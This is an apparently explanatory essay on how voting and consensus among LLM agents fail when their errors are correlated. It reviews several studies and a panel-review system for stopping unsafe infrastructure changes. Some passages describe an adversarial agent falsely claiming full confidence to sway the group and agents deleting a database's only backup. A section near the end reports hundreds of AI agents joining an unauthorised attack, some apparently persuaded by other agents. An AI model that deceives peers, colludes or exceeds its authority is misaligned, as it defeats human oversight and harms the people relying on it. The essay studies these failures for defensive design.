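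Their agents answered school mathematics questions and judged whether requests were safe to fulfil. For each task, the researchers picked ten questions that strong models usually get right and weak models often get wrong. Each agent's answer came with a confidence score. Agents could adopt a more confident neighbour's answer, and the group then chose the answer with the highest average confidence, even if few agents supported it.

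In the most successful version, the score came from a small classifier that read the model's internal activations. Zheng and colleagues had trained it on answers marked as right or wrong. Only one agent in seven was right at the start, but the group's final answer was right on all ten questions in both tasks, even in some networks where most agents were still wrong. When the agents were linked in a chain, for example, only 43% of their final answers were correct.

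So the group succeeded because its agents could recognise a correct answer, and the number of agents that gave it hardly mattered. In arithmetic, an agent can check whether a solution works. A lieutenant can't check an order in the same way, because the commander could have sent either "attack" or "retreat". If nodes could recognise a correct answer perfectly, one good node would be enough among any number of bad ones, as it is when faulty nodes visibly stop.

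The generals' problem requires agreement among the loyal members, so a group with one loyal member and six traitors meets the requirement trivially. The difficulty is that a procedure that tolerates six traitors must also work when there are only two or three, and the loyal majority then receives conflicting messages. Success in the six-traitor case therefore doesn't contradict a theorem about every arrangement.

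The figure of 85.7% also doesn't always mean that six agents were wrong. In another version, the agents stated their confidence. With all seven connected, 70% of the first answers to the mathematics questions were right, so most of the supposedly Byzantine agents must often have been correct. The group ended up right on nine of the ten mathematics questions. It ended up right on three of the safety questions, where only 26% of the first answers were right.

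Lee and colleagues object that relying on stated confidence is a weakness against a real adversary, because a malicious agent can claim to be certain. They tested Zheng and colleagues' method with four strong agents, two weak ones and one adversary that always reported full confidence. The table gives results for networks in which every agent could talk to every other.

| Method and task | Strong agents right at the start | Strong agents right at the end | Group's answer right |
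|---|---|---|---|
| Stated confidence, mathematics | 81% | 50% | 43% |
| Stated confidence, common sense | 85% | 17% | 17% |
| Lee and colleagues' method, mathematics | 81% | 78% | 80% |
| Lee and colleagues' method, common sense | 83% | 82% | 83% |

In Lee and colleagues' method, each agent scores the answers it receives and ignores what the senders claim. It drops up to F of the lowest-scoring answers, where F is the number of Byzantine neighbours it expects, but only those that score below its own. It then reconsiders its answer. This contained the adversary, but the strong agents finished no better than they started. All four ran the same model, GPT-4o-mini for mathematics and GPT-5 for common sense. The results are consistent with the copies missing the same questions and so being unable to correct one another, but the experiment wasn't designed to test this.

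Lee and colleagues prove that any answer an agent keeps scores at least as high as the lowest-scoring answer from a reliable agent. The proof concerns these scores, which the agent's own model assigns. A model that makes a mistake may well score the same mistake highly in another agent's answer and drop the correct answer as the worst of the group. Goel and colleagues found this kind of favouritism when models judged one another.

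### The Six Sigma Agent and its missing correlation

In *The Six Sigma Agent*, Patel, Surendira and colleagues (2026) claim far higher reliability. Their system, from a company called Lyzr, divides a job into small steps and has several models attempt each one. Software groups the answers by meaning and picks the largest group. If no group is large enough, the system draws more samples, up to 13. Patel and colleagues say that models that are wrong 5% of the time can use this method to meet Six Sigma, a manufacturing standard that permits 3.4 defects per million opportunities.

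The claim explicitly assumes that errors in different samples are independent. According to an appendix, the defect rates were calculated with the binomial formula, so they are predictions, not counts of observed errors. Showing by experiment, with 99% confidence, that a system meets the standard would take about 1.35 million consecutive steps without an error. For 13 samples, the formula gives about 1.0 error per million, not the 3.4 stated in the paper.

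Patel and colleagues do estimate how correlated the errors are. They give a correlation of 0.42 for samples from one model, 0.18 with more variation in the sampling, and about 0.08 for models from different families. They also prove a bound on the error rate of a majority vote when errors have a correlation of ρ:

(1 − ρ) × (error rate if independent) + ρp

This is the beta-factor model in another form, with ρp as the floor. Combining their bound with their own correlations gives the following results for p = 0.05:

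| Correlation | Errors per million, 5 samples | Errors per million, 13 samples |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1,160 | 1 |
| 0.08 | 5,100 | 4,000 |
| 0.18 | 9,900 | 9,000 |
| 0.42 | 21,700 | 21,000 |

Even with different model families, the bound is more than a thousand times the advertised rate of 3.4, and increasing the number of samples from five to 13 barely lowers it. The bound is a worst case, so the real system may do better, but the paper gives no reason to expect the advertised rate.

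Patel and colleagues nevertheless conclude that their system can tolerate a correlation of about 0.99. This seems to be an algebra error, because their expression gives one minus the maximum correlation the bound allows. Solving the bound correctly for 13 samples gives a maximum correlation of about 0.00005.

Extra samples also help only if the system draws them. Under the rule as stated, it accepts an answer once 60% of the samples agree, so if a shared mistake produces three matching wrong answers among the first five, the vote ends. Patel and colleagues acknowledge that voting can't correct a bias every model has, and that they saw votes fail when a task was ambiguous or needed specialist knowledge none of the models had.

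2f + 1 agents are enough only because a central program counts all the votes. Their comparison with Byzantine fault tolerance gives a different reason, that a model's error is like a crash, but a mistaken model sends a wrong answer instead of stopping.

### Semantic Quorum Assurance

The most direct comparison between panels of one model and panels of several comes from He and Yu, who designed Semantic Quorum Assurance for agents that manage cloud computing systems. To make a change, an agent submits a proposal with its evidence. A panel of other agents, each with a role such as security auditor or database administrator, reviews the proposal and votes on it. A trusted gate then checks the signed votes and makes the change only if enough of the panel approve.

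The approval rules account for correlation between reviewers. The system estimates how often each pair has made errors together and doesn't put two reviewers on the same panel if their correlation is too high. Riskier proposals need larger panels with lower correlations, and reviewers in critical roles can veto a change. Reviewers cannot make changes themselves, so the worst a faulty one can do is cast a bad vote.

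He and Yu built 500 scenarios from templates, including the deletion of a database's only backup. They used 100 to set the system's parameters and tested it on 120 unsafe and 250 safe proposals from the rest. They ran each proposal five times.

| Method | Unsafe proposals approved | Safe proposals rejected |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed rules | 34.7% | 2.1% |
| One agent | 18.5% | 8.7% |
| Panel of one model | 21.0% | 6.8% |
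| Mixed panel | 0.3% | 3.1% |

The mixed panel approved an unsafe proposal in only about two of 600 trials (0.3%). The panel whose members all ran the same model was no better than a single agent at stopping unsafe changes. It wasn't clearly worse either, because the margins of error overlap and the two methods may have used different models. The one-model panel used a compact, fast model, while the single agent reviewed its own proposal with the model that had written it.

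In simulations, He and Yu also varied how strongly panel members' errors were correlated. The simulated one-model panel approved 4.9% of unsafe proposals when its members' errors were independent, and 21.0% when they were fully correlated. The real one-model panel also approved 21.0%, so its members behaved as if they always failed together. With full correlation, the mixed panel's rate rose to 8.4%. This was lower than the one-model panel's rate, probably because the mixed panel's members differed in accuracy and some had a veto.

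Mixing models helped, and so did the different roles and the vetoes. When the reviewers kept their different models but all received the same generic role, they approved 14.8% of unsafe proposals. Different instructions evidently led them to look for different dangers. Without the vetoes, the rate was 3.7%.

The main reason for caution is that He and Yu tested their own system, built at OpenKedge.io, on scenarios they had written. They also used cases from the same collection of templates both to set the parameters and to run the test. Live systems produce mistakes that no template covers, and the panel's members might share those mistakes.

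Only 30 of the scenarios used to estimate the correlations were unsafe, and they covered three kinds of work. A reviewer that wrongly approves 18.5% of unsafe proposals would make five or six mistakes on those 30, too few to show how often two reviewers make the same mistake. The panel rule also limits only the correlation between pairs of members, which doesn't determine how often three or more fail together.

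### When identical agents are an advantage

Shared training can also be a strength. If developers align one model, so that its aims match what people want from it, every copy of it is aligned too. In *Homogeneity vs. heterogeneity in AI takeoff scenarios* (2020), the AI safety researcher Evan Hubinger predicted that advanced AI systems would probably be very similar, and would therefore tend to be aligned or misaligned together.

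This matters most when one bad agent can do serious damage, as one faulty replica can leak a secret. Each additional kind of model then adds another chance of deploying a dangerous one, and the other agents can't undo the damage by outvoting it. Using one model also lets evaluators concentrate on it instead of dividing their time among ten. But if they miss something, no differently trained agent will be there to notice it.

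Even when agents are aligned, a group that votes on facts needs its members' errors to be independent. The agents that misread the folder called "active" were trying to help, and copies of a perfectly well-meaning model can still make the same factual mistake.

Copies also don't always behave alike, because they receive different inputs. In August 2026, METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, reported that about 700 of some 1,200 agents from OpenAI had joined an unauthorised attack in July. A Byzantine protocol with 1,200 nodes can tolerate at most 399 faults, so 700 would have been too many.

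But these agents weren't running a consensus protocol, and they were exchanging messages. Some may have joined because their training inclined them to, and others because agents that had already joined persuaded them. The numbers alone aren't enough to separate these causes, so researchers would have to give many copies the same opportunity with and without a way to communicate. The distinction matters because isolating agents from one another would stop persuasion but wouldn't remove a tendency they all have from the start.

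### Mixed models, measurements and checks without votes

The obvious remedy is to use several model families. He and Yu's results suggest that this can help a great deal, though how much depends on the task. deVadoss and Artzt suggest also running a simple rule-based program alongside the neural networks, like the Space Shuttle's fifth computer. Such a program may be less capable, but it shares no training data with the models.

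Designers can also measure how correlated the agents' errors are on the task in question, instead of inferring it from which company made each model. The most useful measure is how often more than f agents are wrong on the same case, because that breaks the guarantee. Showing with 99% confidence that this happens in no more than one in 1,000 cases takes about 4,600 test cases with no such failure, each with a known correct answer. The result applies only to cases like those in the test. It also stops being valid when a company updates its model, which He and Yu list among the threats to their own findings. Nor does it cover attacks, because an attacker looks for the rare case that fools every agent instead of choosing cases at random.

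Where possible, it is better to check an answer than to count the agents that support it. A test runs a program and compares its output with the expected result. A proof checker accepts a mathematical proof only if each step follows from the ones before. In both cases, one agent with a correct answer is enough, even if every other agent votes against it. deVadoss and Artzt consider formal proof impractical for large language models, but their objection is about proving that the model itself will behave, which is much harder than checking one piece of its output.

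These checks have their own common-cause failure, because they can test for the wrong thing. In one of He and Yu's examples, a proposal to delete old backup files requires that at least one backup volume still exist. Deleting every file on a volume leaves the volume in place, so the condition would be met even if no backups survived. The fixed rules in their experiment had a similar weakness. They checked only the form of a request, not the reasons for it, and let through more than a third of the unsafe proposals.

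The people or models who write the checks therefore need to be independent of the agents under test. In the repeat of Knight and Leveson's experiment, many AI-written programs calculated the wrong circle. If the same models had written the tests, they might have made the same mistake in them, and the programs would have passed.
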